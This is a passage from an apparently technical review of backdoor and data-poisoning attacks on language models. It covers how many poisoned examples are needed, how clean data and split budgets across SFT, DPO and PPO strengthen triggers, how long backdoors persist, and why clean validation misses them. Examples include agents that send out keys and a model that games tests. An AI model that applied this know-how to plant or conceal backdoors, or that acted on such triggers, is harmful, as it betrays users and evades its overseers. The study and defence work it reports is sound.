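Past the same threshold, GPT-3.5-turbo instead said "Sure" to almost every triggered request and then stopped. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger safety training, which separates agreeing to a request from carrying it out. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5-turbo copied its training data more exactly, since every poisoned answer ended after one word. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

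In another test, they removed every harmful request from the training data and attached the trigger to ordinary questions. The one-billion-parameter Llama then gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of harmful requests with the trigger and about 5 per cent of those without it. The models also needed about 150 poisoned examples to say "Sure" reliably. This form of the attack is much weaker, but no record's subject or answer would look suspicious.

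| Study | Model | Planted behaviour | Examples in dataset | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Complying with harmful requests | 1,000 to 100,000 | About 30 to 34 for 80% ASR, by the fitted equation |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Answering in German | 1,000 to 100,000 | 50 to 90 for more than 80% ASR |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama, 1B and 8B | Saying "Sure", then complying | 1,000 to 10,000 | About 50 for 60% to 80% ASR |
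| *SilentCall* | Qwen3-4B | Issuing a hidden tool call | About 800 to 6,400 | Usually about 1,000 for 90% ASR |

### Random poison understates the worst case

Most experiments draw their poisoned examples at random from a larger pool, but a real attacker can choose them. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that choice matters by keeping the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples fixed. Across three backdoors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 3 to 80 per cent depending only on which poisoned examples were used.

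The first backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests, the second made it output a destructive computer command, and the third made it agree to harmful requests. The table gives results from the larger training runs, which used five to nine poisoned examples among 900 to 1,000 clean ones.

| Backdoor | Random examples, average ASR | Chosen examples, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 20% | 80% |
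| Outputting a destructive command | 29% | 69% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 34% | 58% |

The gap also appeared when Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned a far larger model, the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5, on 200 clean examples and two poisoned ones. Random pairs averaged an ASR of 16 per cent, the best of 200 random pairs reached 46 per cent, and the chosen pair reached 72 per cent.

These poison counts aren't comparable with the much higher ones in the previous table. In the larger Llama runs, the model went through the data 100 times, so nine poisoned examples amounted to 900 exposures. Choosing the examples also took hundreds or thousands of trial training runs, which an attacker would have to run on a similar model. Examples chosen for one model only partly carried over to others. For two of the three backdoors, they worked better than randomly chosen ones on six of nine other models,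 and for the third, on four of nine.

One check shows that the count rule depends on batch size. It doubled the clean data and kept the chosen poison the same. ASR fell to zero when every update averaged over the whole dataset, but some runs still reached 71 per cent with the small batches normally used in training. Doubling the clean data halves the poison's share of each full-dataset update and leaves the number of updates unchanged. With small batches, the extra clean data mostly add more updates. The count rule therefore applies to small-batch training, and even there the results varied widely between runs.

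### When clean data strengthen the poison

In the results described so far, extra clean data either made little difference or weakened the backdoor. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which poisoned examples did almost nothing until clean ones were added.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, the effect described earlier, in which a misaligned model's number sequences passed on its misalignment. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name, which served as the trigger. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. The copy never answered in German, whether or not the user gave the trigger name.

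Next the researchers mixed the 5,000 poisoned lists with 100,000 number lists that Qwen3-8B had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. The model trained on this mixture answered 72 per cent of ordinary questions in German when the user gave the trigger name, and none otherwise. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because the 5,000 poisoned lists alone still had no effect when the model was trained on them for as many steps as on the mixture. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone produced German answers to at most 4 per cent of questions.

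The researchers also varied the poison rate while keeping each dataset at 30,000 lists. The share of German answers was zero with no poison, rose to an average of 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned, and returned to zero when all of them were. A second set of runs averaged only 36.7 per cent at 30 per cent poison, so the height of the peak is less certain than the rise and fall.

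A second experiment used no teacher model. Earlier research had found that a model trained on obsolete bird names may start to write as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Clarke and colleagues attached the trigger name to 600 examples of obsolete bird names. On their own, these examples produced the old-fashioned persona in 8.1 per cent of Qwen3-8B's triggered answers. With 20,000 current bird names added under other user names, the share rose to 71.9 per cent. These percentages are probably too high. A language model judged the answers, and when a person checked 220 answers it had marked as old-fashioned in the related Gemma runs, only 55.5 per cent showed a coherent persona.

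The third experiment matters most for safety. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the stated test for a task, under a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that asked it to do whatever would pass. The clean examples were honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. Each dataset had 970 examples. The model was then asked unrelated questions under the system prompt from the poisoned examples. When all the training examples were poisoned, 6.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, against 4.3 per cent before training. When 20 per cent were poisoned, the figure was 15.7 per cent. In one such answer, the model said that a child who had swallowed a button battery needed no help.

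The total number of examples was fixed, so the clean examples in this test replaced poisoned ones, and 194 poisoned examples did more harm than 970. The rate was 4.5 per cent under the ordinary prompt, so a test with that prompt would have found nothing wrong. The effect is modest, though, and the researchers reported each run at its worst point in training, which raises the figures slightly.

In two experiments, the extra clean data had to resemble the poison. The German answers disappeared when Alpaca, the general instruction dataset, replaced all the clean number lists, and general instructions had no effect in the bird-name experiment either. But in the misalignment experiment Alpaca produced a rate of 9.7 per cent, so a common public dataset may sometimes provide enough contrast.

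The backdoor also required a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect and 500 had a weak effect. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with ridge regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of features to data while penalising large weights. The penalty represents fine-tuning's tendency to keep a model close to where it started. One feature represents the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the other represents the trigger.

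Suppose the task feature has size 3 and the trigger feature has size 1, because the task shapes the whole exchange while the trigger is a single name. Let the trait be 1 in every poisoned example. To fit the poisoned data, the two weights must satisfy

$$3\,w_{\text{task}} + 1\,w_{\text{trigger}} = 1$$

Many pairs of weights give the required prediction of 1. One pair puts a weight of 0 on the number task and 1 on the trigger, and the squares of these weights add up to 1. Weights of 0.3 and 0.1 fit equally well (3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1), but their squares add up to only 0.1, the smallest total of any pair that fits. Even a negligible penalty on the squared weights therefore favours the second pair. With those weights, an ordinary question that contains the trigger name but no number task gets a prediction of only 0.1.

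Adding many clean examples of the same task, without the trigger or the trait, pushes the task weight almost to zero, because these examples require 3 × *w*(task) = 0. Only the trigger weight can then account for the poisoned examples, so it rises to almost 1. The same question with the trigger name now gets a prediction of nearly 1.

The general formula in the paper gives the same values. It expresses *L*, the fraction of the trait that the trigger alone predicts, as

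$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant *a* is the penalty divided by the squared size of the task feature, and *c* is the penalty divided by the squared size of the trigger feature, so *c* is nine times *a* in the toy case. With no clean data and a negligible penalty, *L* is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. With ample clean data of the same kind, the last term vanishes and *L* approaches 1.

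With a penalty of 1 and 100 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.10 with no clean examples, 0.52 with one, 0.90 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred. Real models need far more examples, but the curve has the same shape. If the clean data are unrelated, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 0.10 regardless of the number of clean examples. Clean data can't reduce the term *c*/*n*ₚ, so this term accounts for the minimum amount of poison.

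The toy weights also give predictions for other inputs:

| Input | Poison only | Poison with ample matching clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Training task, with trigger | 1.0 | Nearly 1 |
| Training task, without trigger | 0.9 | Nearly 0 |
| New task, with trigger | 0.1 | Nearly 1 |

Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. A small image classifier trained on the poisoned set read patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, but it also read 83.5 per cent of unpatched ones as 7. It read only 9.8 per cent of patched pictures of other digits as 7. Including clean pictures of 0 to 4 in training largely removed the mistakes on unpatched digits and raised the rate for patched pictures of other digits to 60.5 per cent.

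Measurements of the model's internal states also agree with the explanation. The researchers compared two trained models with the original and looked for a shift along the direction that an instruction to answer in German produces. In a model trained only on poisoned examples, the shift was small and appeared with every name, though it was somewhat larger for the trigger name. In a model trained on the mixture, it was six times as large for the trigger name and nearly absent for other names.

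The regression leaves some results unexplained. It predicts that poison alone is never enough to install a backdoor, which the Gemma runs contradict. It also omits the training algorithm, yet the German backdoor did not appear when the researchers used plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, a common method that adapts the step size for each weight. Almost all the language-model experiments used LoRA on two small models. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's weights, it learned the backdoor in all nine runs but later lost it in six.

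### What this changes about the count rule

The findings of Souly et al. and Clarke et al. are compatible because they concern different tests and different clean data. The Llama experiments trained on triggered harmful requests and tested on more such requests, as in the first row of the table above, where poison works with or without contrast. The German experiment trained on number lists and tested on conversation, as in the last row.

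The Llama datasets also contained one refusal for every poisoned example, so the number of refusals rose with the amount of poison. These refusals supply the kind of contrast that the regression requires. The clean data that grew a hundredfold were harmless instructions, which resemble the poison much less than the refusals do. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that adding unrelated clean data does little to weaken a backdoor that the poison and its matching refusals can already install.

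In the accounting company's case, an attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, but that number alone can't predict whether it will succeed. Suppose one supplier's records all carry the same unusual header and a faint bad trait. Training on these records alone might not change the assistant's behaviour. But if the company mixes them with thousands of its own records that have the same format and no header, the contrast teaches the assistant to treat the header as a trigger. Both sources could still pass a check that tests each one separately before mixing.

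## How poison and clean training interact across successive stages

A backdoor planted during SFT may not survive later training. In the accounting company's case, clean preference pairs from the vendor might weaken the backdoor, while poisoned pairs might reinforce it. Sanderson and colleagues tested such combinations by poisoning SFT, DPO and reward-model data, separately and together, using Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

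### Poison in SFT, in DPO or in both

The SFT dataset had 24,500 examples, of which 20,000 were ordinary Alpaca instructions and 4,500 were harmful requests paired with refusals. To poison a refusal example, the researchers added a trigger phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2 per cent) produced an attack success rate above 90 per cent straight after SFT. The models still refused nearly all harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

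The preference pairs came from the harmlessness part of a public Anthropic dataset. To poison a pair, the researchers added the same trigger to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. After training, they put 250 held-out harmful requests to each model and checked the replies for compliance. These are the main results for the smallest model, Qwen 1.7B:

| SFT refusals poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | ASR after DPO |
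|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Clean DPO also brought ASR close to zero in the other three models.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without removing it. They call the two attacks "additive" and say that an attacker with a fixed budget does better by splitting it between the stages. They also describe a "single-attacker illusion", in which each attack looks negligible when tested alone. This description fits the SFT attack but not the preference attack, which succeeded on 232 of the 250 requests with only 1.5 per cent of the preference pairs poisoned.

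### Equal percentages are not equal budgets

The budget comparison adds percentages of two different datasets. The SFT figure is a share of the 4,500 refusals, so 0.5 per cent is about 22 records. The DPO figure is a share of the preference pairs, and the paper doesn't give their number. If there are *P* pairs, the three attacks that involve DPO need these numbers of poisoned records:

| Attack | Total as the paper counts it | Poisoned records | If *P* is 40,000 | ASR |
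|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 1.5% | 0.015*P* | 600 | 92.8% |
| Split, mostly DPO | 1.5% | 22 + 0.01*P* | 422 | 100% |
| Split, mostly SFT | 2.5% | 90 + 0.005*P* | 290 | 60.8% |

The first two attacks use the same number of records only if *P* is about 4,500. With more pairs than that, the split attack uses fewer records and still does better, which makes the case for splitting stronger than the paper suggests. If *P* exceeds about 13,500, the last row has a smaller budget than the row above it, although it appears to have a larger one, so its lower ASR is less surprising.

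Even a count of records doesn't measure the attacker's effort. Anyone may be able to contribute to the public instruction dataset, but an attacker has to be one of the vendor's annotators to swap preference labels.

In these results, SFT poison makes DPO poison more effective, so the two interact rather than simply adding up. SFT poison followed by clean DPO gave an ASR of zero, so if the effects were additive, SFT poison would contribute nothing to the combined attack. But DPO poison alone reached an ASR of 100 per cent only when 2 per cent of the pairs were poisoned, and with a little SFT poison, 1 per cent was enough.

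The size of that interaction is hard to judge from ASR because both attacks came close to the maximum. The split attack succeeded on 18 more of the 250 requests than the DPO-only attack. Two other measurements are more informative. The split attack reached a high ASR earlier in DPO training, and a clean reward model rated triggered replies as more harmful when there had been more SFT poison. Both results suggest that SFT poison helps the later DPO attack.

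### Why a poisoned reward model needs a poisoned starting point

PPO gave a different pattern. Poisoned SFT followed by PPO with a clean reward model again produced an ASR near zero, as did clean SFT followed by PPO with a reward model trained on 5 per cent poisoned pairs. Combining poisoned SFT with the poisoned reward model produced a working backdoor in the larger models. In Llama-3 8B, about 22 poisoned SFT records were enough for a poisoned reward model to make the triggered replies clearly more harmful. These PPO results fit Sanderson and colleagues' description of the attacks as complementary.

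PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model suggests why. Let β be the strength of that penalty. Suppose the model can only comply or refuse, and let *d* be the reward for complying minus the reward for refusing. The policy that best balances reward and drift then satisfies

$$\text{odds of complying after PPO} = \text{odds before PPO} \times e^{\,d/\beta}$$

The researchers set β to 0.3. Take invented rewards for requests containing the trigger, with *d* at −2 for an honest reward model and +1 for a poisoned one:

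| SFT data | Complies with trigger before PPO | After PPO, honest reward model | After PPO, poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1% | Almost 0% | 2.7% |
| Poisoned | 90% | 1.1% | 99.6% |

The poisoned reward model multiplies the odds by 28 in both rows, but after clean SFT the odds are too low for that to matter much. Real training probably widens the gap, because PPO learns only from answers the model writes. If the model never complies, there are no harmful answers for the poisoned reward model to reward. DPO learns from answers already in the dataset, so it can raise the probability of an answer the model would never have written. This would explain why poisoned preference data worked on its own under DPO but not under PPO.

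The DPO pipeline trained all the weights, while the PPO pipeline used LoRA and a stronger drift penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

The formula also doesn't explain why Qwen 1.7B resisted the combined PPO attack, even with 10 per cent of the reward model's pairs poisoned. The researchers attribute this to limited capacity, but the same model readily learned the backdoor under DPO, so it was large enough to hold one. A small reward model may be limited in what it can learn about the trigger, but they didn't test this.

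### Different attackers and a third stage

The attacks so far used one trigger throughout. Sanderson and colleagues also gave Llama-3 8B a different trigger in each stage, as if two attackers who didn't know about each other had each poisoned one dataset. They poisoned 1 per cent of the SFT refusals and 1 per cent of the preference pairs. A clean reward model, which gives lower scores to more harmful replies, then scored the results:

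| Trigger in the harmful request | Average score after DPO |
|---|---|
| None | 1.14 |
| SFT trigger | 0.44 |
| DPO trigger | −5.23 |
| Both | Close to the DPO trigger alone |

When the two stages used different triggers, the later poison dominated. In the PPO version, with 3 per cent of the reward model's pairs poisoned, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the later trigger had almost none. The strong combined attacks therefore depended on using the same trigger in both stages. Independent attackers are unlikely to choose the same trigger, so the more serious threat is a single attacker, or a coordinated group, with access to two data sources.

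Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found a similar advantage for late data within pretraining. They added detectable noise to some of the training text, and noise that came later in training left a clearer trace in the model.

The longest pipeline ran SFT, DPO and PPO in turn, with 5 per cent of the reward model's pairs poisoned. When the attacker also poisoned SFT but the DPO data were clean, the backdoor was largely gone before PPO began, and the poisoned reward model didn't restore it. Backdoors survived into PPO when they were planted in DPO or when all three stages were poisoned. Llama-3 8B and Qwen 8B showed the same pattern.

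### Inactive or erased

Sanderson and colleagues claim that clean training only deactivates the backdoor, based on the attacks that poisoned both stages. In those runs, the backdoor never went through a clean stage, because DPO began with a working backdoor and immediately trained on more examples of the same trigger. The runs show that later poison can maintain a backdoor, but not that it can revive one that clean training has suppressed. An attempt to revive a suppressed backdoor in the three-stage pipeline failed.

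In the toy model from the previous section, the weight *h* covers harmful requests in general and *t* covers the trigger. After poisoning, the model complied with 96 per cent of triggered requests and 5 per cent of plain ones. Clean safety data don't contain the trigger, so in this model they can lower *h* but cannot change *t*. Lowering *h* by 7.8 makes the backdoor inactive by reducing compliance with triggered requests to 1 per cent, but the trigger still multiplies the odds of complying by about 450. Erasing the backdoor would require bringing *t* back to zero.

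DPO can lower *h* this far because its steps don't shrink as quickly as those of SFT. With a step size of 0.5, one plain harmful request lowers *h* by

$$\text{SFT: } \frac{0.5}{1+e^{-h}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{0.5\,\beta}{1+e^{\beta s}}$$

where *s* is how far *h* has already fallen during DPO. The SFT step depends on how often the model still complies, so it almost vanishes once the model refuses reliably. The DPO step depends on how far the model has moved from its frozen copy. With β at 0.1, the value used in the DPO experiments, both steps start at about 0.025. After *h* has fallen by 3, the SFT step is about 0.001 and the DPO step is still 0.021. Bringing triggered compliance down to 1 per cent takes about 390 preference pairs with DPO but about 90,000 refusals with SFT. Real models share weights between far more features, so these counts are only illustrative.

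An inactive backdoor could return without new poison in the accounting company's third stage, which is another round of SFT. Suppose the customer logs weaken refusals in general, as harmless data sometimes do, and raise *h* by 6. The toy model would then comply with 80 per cent of triggered requests but less than 1 per cent of plain ones. Sanderson and colleagues didn't run a second SFT stage, so it isn't known whether the backdoor would return in their models.

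The failed revival in the three-stage pipeline is inconclusive. In the PPO formula, a poisoned reward model multiplies the remaining odds of complying, and those odds may have been too low for the effect to be visible. Three other tests would be more informative.

The simplest approach is to measure probabilities as well as attack success rate (ASR). If a model complies with one in 10,000 triggered requests and one in five million plain ones, a test with 250 requests of each kind will probably show an ASR of zero for both. Comparing the probability the model gives to a harmful answer with and without the trigger would reveal the difference. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind alongside ASR.

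Another test measures how quickly a repaired model relearns the backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applied several repair methods to poisoned image classifiers until ASR was very low, then retrained the models for five passes on 1,000 images, including a few poisoned ones. With two of the best repair methods, ASR recovered to about 82 and 85 per cent on average. ASR stayed low after the same retraining in models that had never been poisoned, so the repaired models must have kept some trace of the backdoor. It also stayed low in models repaired with real triggered images and their correct labels, which suggests that a backdoor can be erased when the defender knows the trigger.

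For a language model, the same test would need two copies of the pipeline, one with poisoned SFT data and one with clean SFT data. Both copies would go through clean DPO and then train on the same few poisoned examples. If the first copy learned the backdoor faster, that would show that a trace of the original poisoning remained. The second copy is essential because a few dozen examples can plant a new backdoor in a clean model.

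Backdoors can also be found in a model's weights. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, compared the weight changes from poisoned and clean fine-tuning in models that answer questions about images. Most of the main directions of change were similar, but a few appeared only in the poisoned models. Removing them reduced ASR to zero. Clean fine-tuning and three other common repair methods left at least 93 per cent of the weight change along these directions, measured by its squared size. This is direct evidence that clean training can leave the weight changes behind a backdoor largely intact, though these backdoors used visual triggers and a small adapter.

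### Backdoors that outlast clean training

The best-known evidence for persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They trained backdoors into one of Anthropic's Claude models and then gave it standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in those with chain-of-thought reasoning hidden from the user. SFT was the most effective safety method, especially on smaller models. With PPO, one version of a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code became slightly stronger. Zhan and colleagues report that the original researchers considered noise and improved coding ability as possible explanations.

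That study showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but its researchers controlled how the backdoor was trained. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested whether an outsider's poison could also last. It poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data and counted an attack as persistent if it still had a measurable effect after clean SFT and DPO, compared with unpoisoned models. One backdoor far exceeded this minimal requirement, making some of the finished models produce gibberish for up to 100 per cent of triggered prompts.

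In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* extended the test to a model that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the model download and run an attacker's script. One trigger was a kind of file path that can occur in ordinary requests, and the other was a rare string. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after each clean stage for the four-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

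| Trigger and counting rule | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, any of 32 attempts succeeds | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path, single attempt | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, any of 32 attempts succeeds | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single attempt | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of about 92 per cent therefore corresponds to success on about half of attempts. Counting any success in 32 attempts makes sense for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but it doesn't show how the successes are distributed. If every attempt with the rare string had the same 1.8 per cent chance, about 44 per cent of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. The observed figure was 10.5 per cent, so the successes were concentrated in certain prompts and training runs. Whether success is counted per attempt or at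 least once in 32, the later clean stages barely weakened the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues found that backdoors faded under clean training, but at very different speeds. One backdoor made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. During at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, the attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data. In one run, the model soon stopped responding to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, while the real trigger kept much of its effect, which made the backdoor harder to find by accident.

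Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. Fine-tuning the Pythia model on 2,000 German questions without the trigger, paired with English answers, reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30 per cent. The poisoned models initially had a strong tendency to answer in German, so each example could produce a large correction.

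Zhan and colleagues give a more general account of when clean training weakens a backdoor. They trained three coding agents to send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker when the trigger appeared, and then fine-tuned the agents on successful, harmless coding tasks. For one small step of clean training, the backdoor's loss changes approximately as follows:

$$L_{\text{backdoor}}^{\text{after}} \approx L_{\text{backdoor}}^{\text{before}} - \eta\; G_{\text{backdoor}} \cdot G_{\text{clean}}$$

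A lower backdoor loss means that the model is more likely to produce the attacker's command when it sees the trigger. The learning rate is η, and each *G* is a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, the clean step weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the step has almost no effect, and if it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. The measured value, after rescaling, was negative for all three agents, and ASR did fall sharply during 3,000 steps of clean SFT:

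| Agent | Before clean training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Reinforcement learning on coding tasks left what remained of the backdoor almost unchanged. When the trigger came earlier in the interaction, ASR in the largest agent rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but that is only six more successes in 100 prompts. How much of the backdoor survived SFT also depended on how firmly the model had learned it. After the same clean SFT, the weakest backdoors kept an ASR of 23 per cent and the strongest up to 95 per cent.

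### Why the results differ

The planted behaviour is probably the most important difference between these studies. Sanderson and colleagues planted compliance with harmful requests, which is exactly what their clean preference pairs taught the model to avoid. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* took its DPO pairs from the same Anthropic dataset, but safety conversations contain little about which commands to run on a computer. The gradients from clean DPO therefore conflict strongly with the first kind of backdoor and hardly at all with the second.

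The 2024 pretraining study is a better-controlled comparison because it planted four behaviours at the same poison rate and gave the models the same kinds of clean training. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, three of the behaviours measurably persisted: producing gibberish, revealing the prompt and promoting false beliefs. Compliance with harmful requests, which safety training opposes most directly, persisted less.

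The clean training also differed in strength. Sanderson and colleagues ran DPO with five times the learning rate and half the drift penalty of the October 2026 pretraining study. That study made only about 220 DPO updates, in batches of 128. With batches of 16, one pass through 40,000 pairs would take 2,500 updates. Stronger DPO might have weakened the command-running backdoor too. Planting both behaviours in one model and then running DPO on it would show how much of the disagreement comes from the behaviour itself.

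The stage at which the poison enters may also matter, but the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the amount of poison. The October 2026 models were pretrained on about 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, while the SFT attacks that clean DPO suppressed used at most 180 records. The pretraining backdoor therefore had far more opportunity to be firmly learned, and firmly learned backdoors survive better. The poison's form also mattered, as documents that stated the trigger and its effect as a fact left a much stronger backdoor than example conversations did, even at the same poison rate.

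Model size doesn't explain the disagreement by itself. In the pretraining study, the single-attempt ASR for the file-path trigger rose from 0.7 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 50.9 per cent at four billion, and *Sleeper Agents* also found more persistence in larger models. But clean DPO suppressed the SFT backdoor at every size up to eight billion. In the coding experiments, the 30-billion-parameter agent kept less of its backdoor than the seven-billion-parameter one. However, planting the backdoor had also reduced the number of test tasks the larger agent solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

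For the accounting company, it therefore matters both whether the vendor's preference pairs are clean and what they are about. The clean DPO data that suppressed the SFT backdoor consisted of conversations about harmful requests. The company's 20,000 pairs compare answers to accounting questions and may contain no harmful requests. Training on them could improve the assistant's explanations of sales tax and still leave a backdoor from the public instruction dataset almost untouched.

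## Choosing a checkpoint with clean validation data

The accounting company has to choose which stage-one checkpoint to pass on to the preference stage, and any backdoor in that checkpoint carries over. An attacker who can write validation records can influence the choice directly. But even if the company scores the checkpoints on a clean, trusted validation set, it can still choose a backdoored one.

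### The selection rule

Most training software can make the choice automatically. The program saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, scores it on the validation set and records which one is best so far. It stops after a set number of evaluations in a row without a new best, a number known as the patience. The company then keeps the checkpoint

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t \le T} V(t), \qquad V(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s(\theta_t, x_i)$$

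Here θₜ stands for the weights at evaluation *t*, *x*ᵢ is one of *m* validation prompts, and *s* is the score for the model's answer. The last evaluation, *T*, happens when training reaches its patience limit or the end of its schedule. If a team tracks validation loss instead, it keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

Suppose the company evaluates every 500 updates and gets scores of 71.0, 75.2, 77.1, 78.0, 77.6 and 77.9. With a patience of two, training stops at update 3,000 and the company keeps the checkpoint from update 2,000. That checkpoint beats the last one by only 0.1 points. If their predictions differ on a tenth of 2,500 validation records, chance alone typically moves the difference in scores by about 0.6 points, so the rule chooses almost at random among checkpoints near the peak.

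"Early stopping" usually means this rule, which keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation score. But as a defence against backdoors, it means ending training before that peak and accepting a lower score.

### Why clean scores miss a backdoor

*V*(*t*) depends only on the answers to the validation prompts. If no prompt contains the trigger, two checkpoints that answer them identically get the same score, even if one complies with every triggered request and the other refuses them all. A larger clean validation set measures ordinary performance more precisely but still doesn't show how a checkpoint responds to the trigger.

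In an early demonstration with image classifiers, *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) altered training pictures of dogs to make a network label one particular picture of a bird as a dog. The altered pictures still looked normal. The researchers trained 72 networks on clean data, 72 with 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned and 72 with 5 per cent poisoned. Validation accuracy levelled off at about 80 per cent in all three groups, and the curves were indistinguishable throughout training.

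Meanwhile, the networks diverged in how they classified the bird. The researchers tracked a loss that is positive when the network labels the bird correctly and negative when it labels it a dog. The loss settled around 12 with clean data, around zero with 0.5 per cent poison and around −6 with 5 per cent. The owner of such a network couldn't track this loss without knowing which picture the attacker had chosen. This attack has no trigger, but like a backdoor, it escapes validation because the affected input isn't in the validation set.

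Language models show the same pattern. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports results for 30 adapters trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Adapters trained with 17 poisoned examples averaged 95.1 per cent clean accuracy and a 39 per cent attack success rate (ASR). Those trained with 21 had the same average clean accuracy but an average ASR of 79 per cent. The adapters were trained separately and were not checkpoints from one run, but a company comparing their clean accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the safer ones.

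*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found that poisoned versions of an agent matched the unpoisoned one on ordinary command-line tasks after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the task scores, but the backdoor remained.

### Stopping before the backdoor forms

If a model learns its task before it learns the backdoor, the owner might be able to stop training in between. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) saw this order in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, where they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Their poisoned examples trained it to treat any review containing a chosen phrase as positive. Validation accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, while attack success climbed gradually.

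The researchers followed normal practice and stopped at the validation peak. With 50 poisoned examples containing the phrase, the attack still succeeded every time, so the usual selection rule had led them to keep a backdoored model. None of their attacks on this model lowered validation accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8 to 94.7 per cent.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* measured how much stopping training earlier reduces the effect of poisoned data. The researchers trained Tk-Instruct, an instruction-following model with three billion parameters, on ten classification datasets with about 500 examples each. They added 100 poisoned examples, which were negative texts that contained a chosen name and were labelled positive. After ten passes through the data, the model misclassified 92.8 per cent of negative test texts containing the name as positive.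 After two passes, it misclassified 21.4 per cent, but validation accuracy was 4.5 per cent lower than after ten.

The biggest changes in attack success came after three to six passes, and larger models needed fewer passes to reach the same level. The researchers suggest that the model learns poisoned examples slowly because they are outliers in the training data. In such a run, choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation score favours a later one with a stronger backdoor.

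### When the backdoor forms first

Models can also learn poisoned data faster than clean data. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine attacks on image classifiers, with 10 per cent of the training data poisoned. In every case, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six of the attacks the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. *BackdoorBench* (2024) describes this pattern as common in image models but reports exceptions in which the model learned the poisoned images more slowly and still ended up with a strong backdoor.

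The amount of poison probably explains much of the disagreement. In two passes, Tk-Instruct trained on poisoned examples 200 times, while the image classifiers did so about 10,000 times. Poisoned images also share a simple pattern tied to one label, whereas the network has to learn the ordinary task from scratch.

More recent language models can learn a backdoor in less than one pass over the training data. Souly and colleagues closely examined a backdoored Llama model that had trained for only about 31 updates, which left little opportunity to stop training early.

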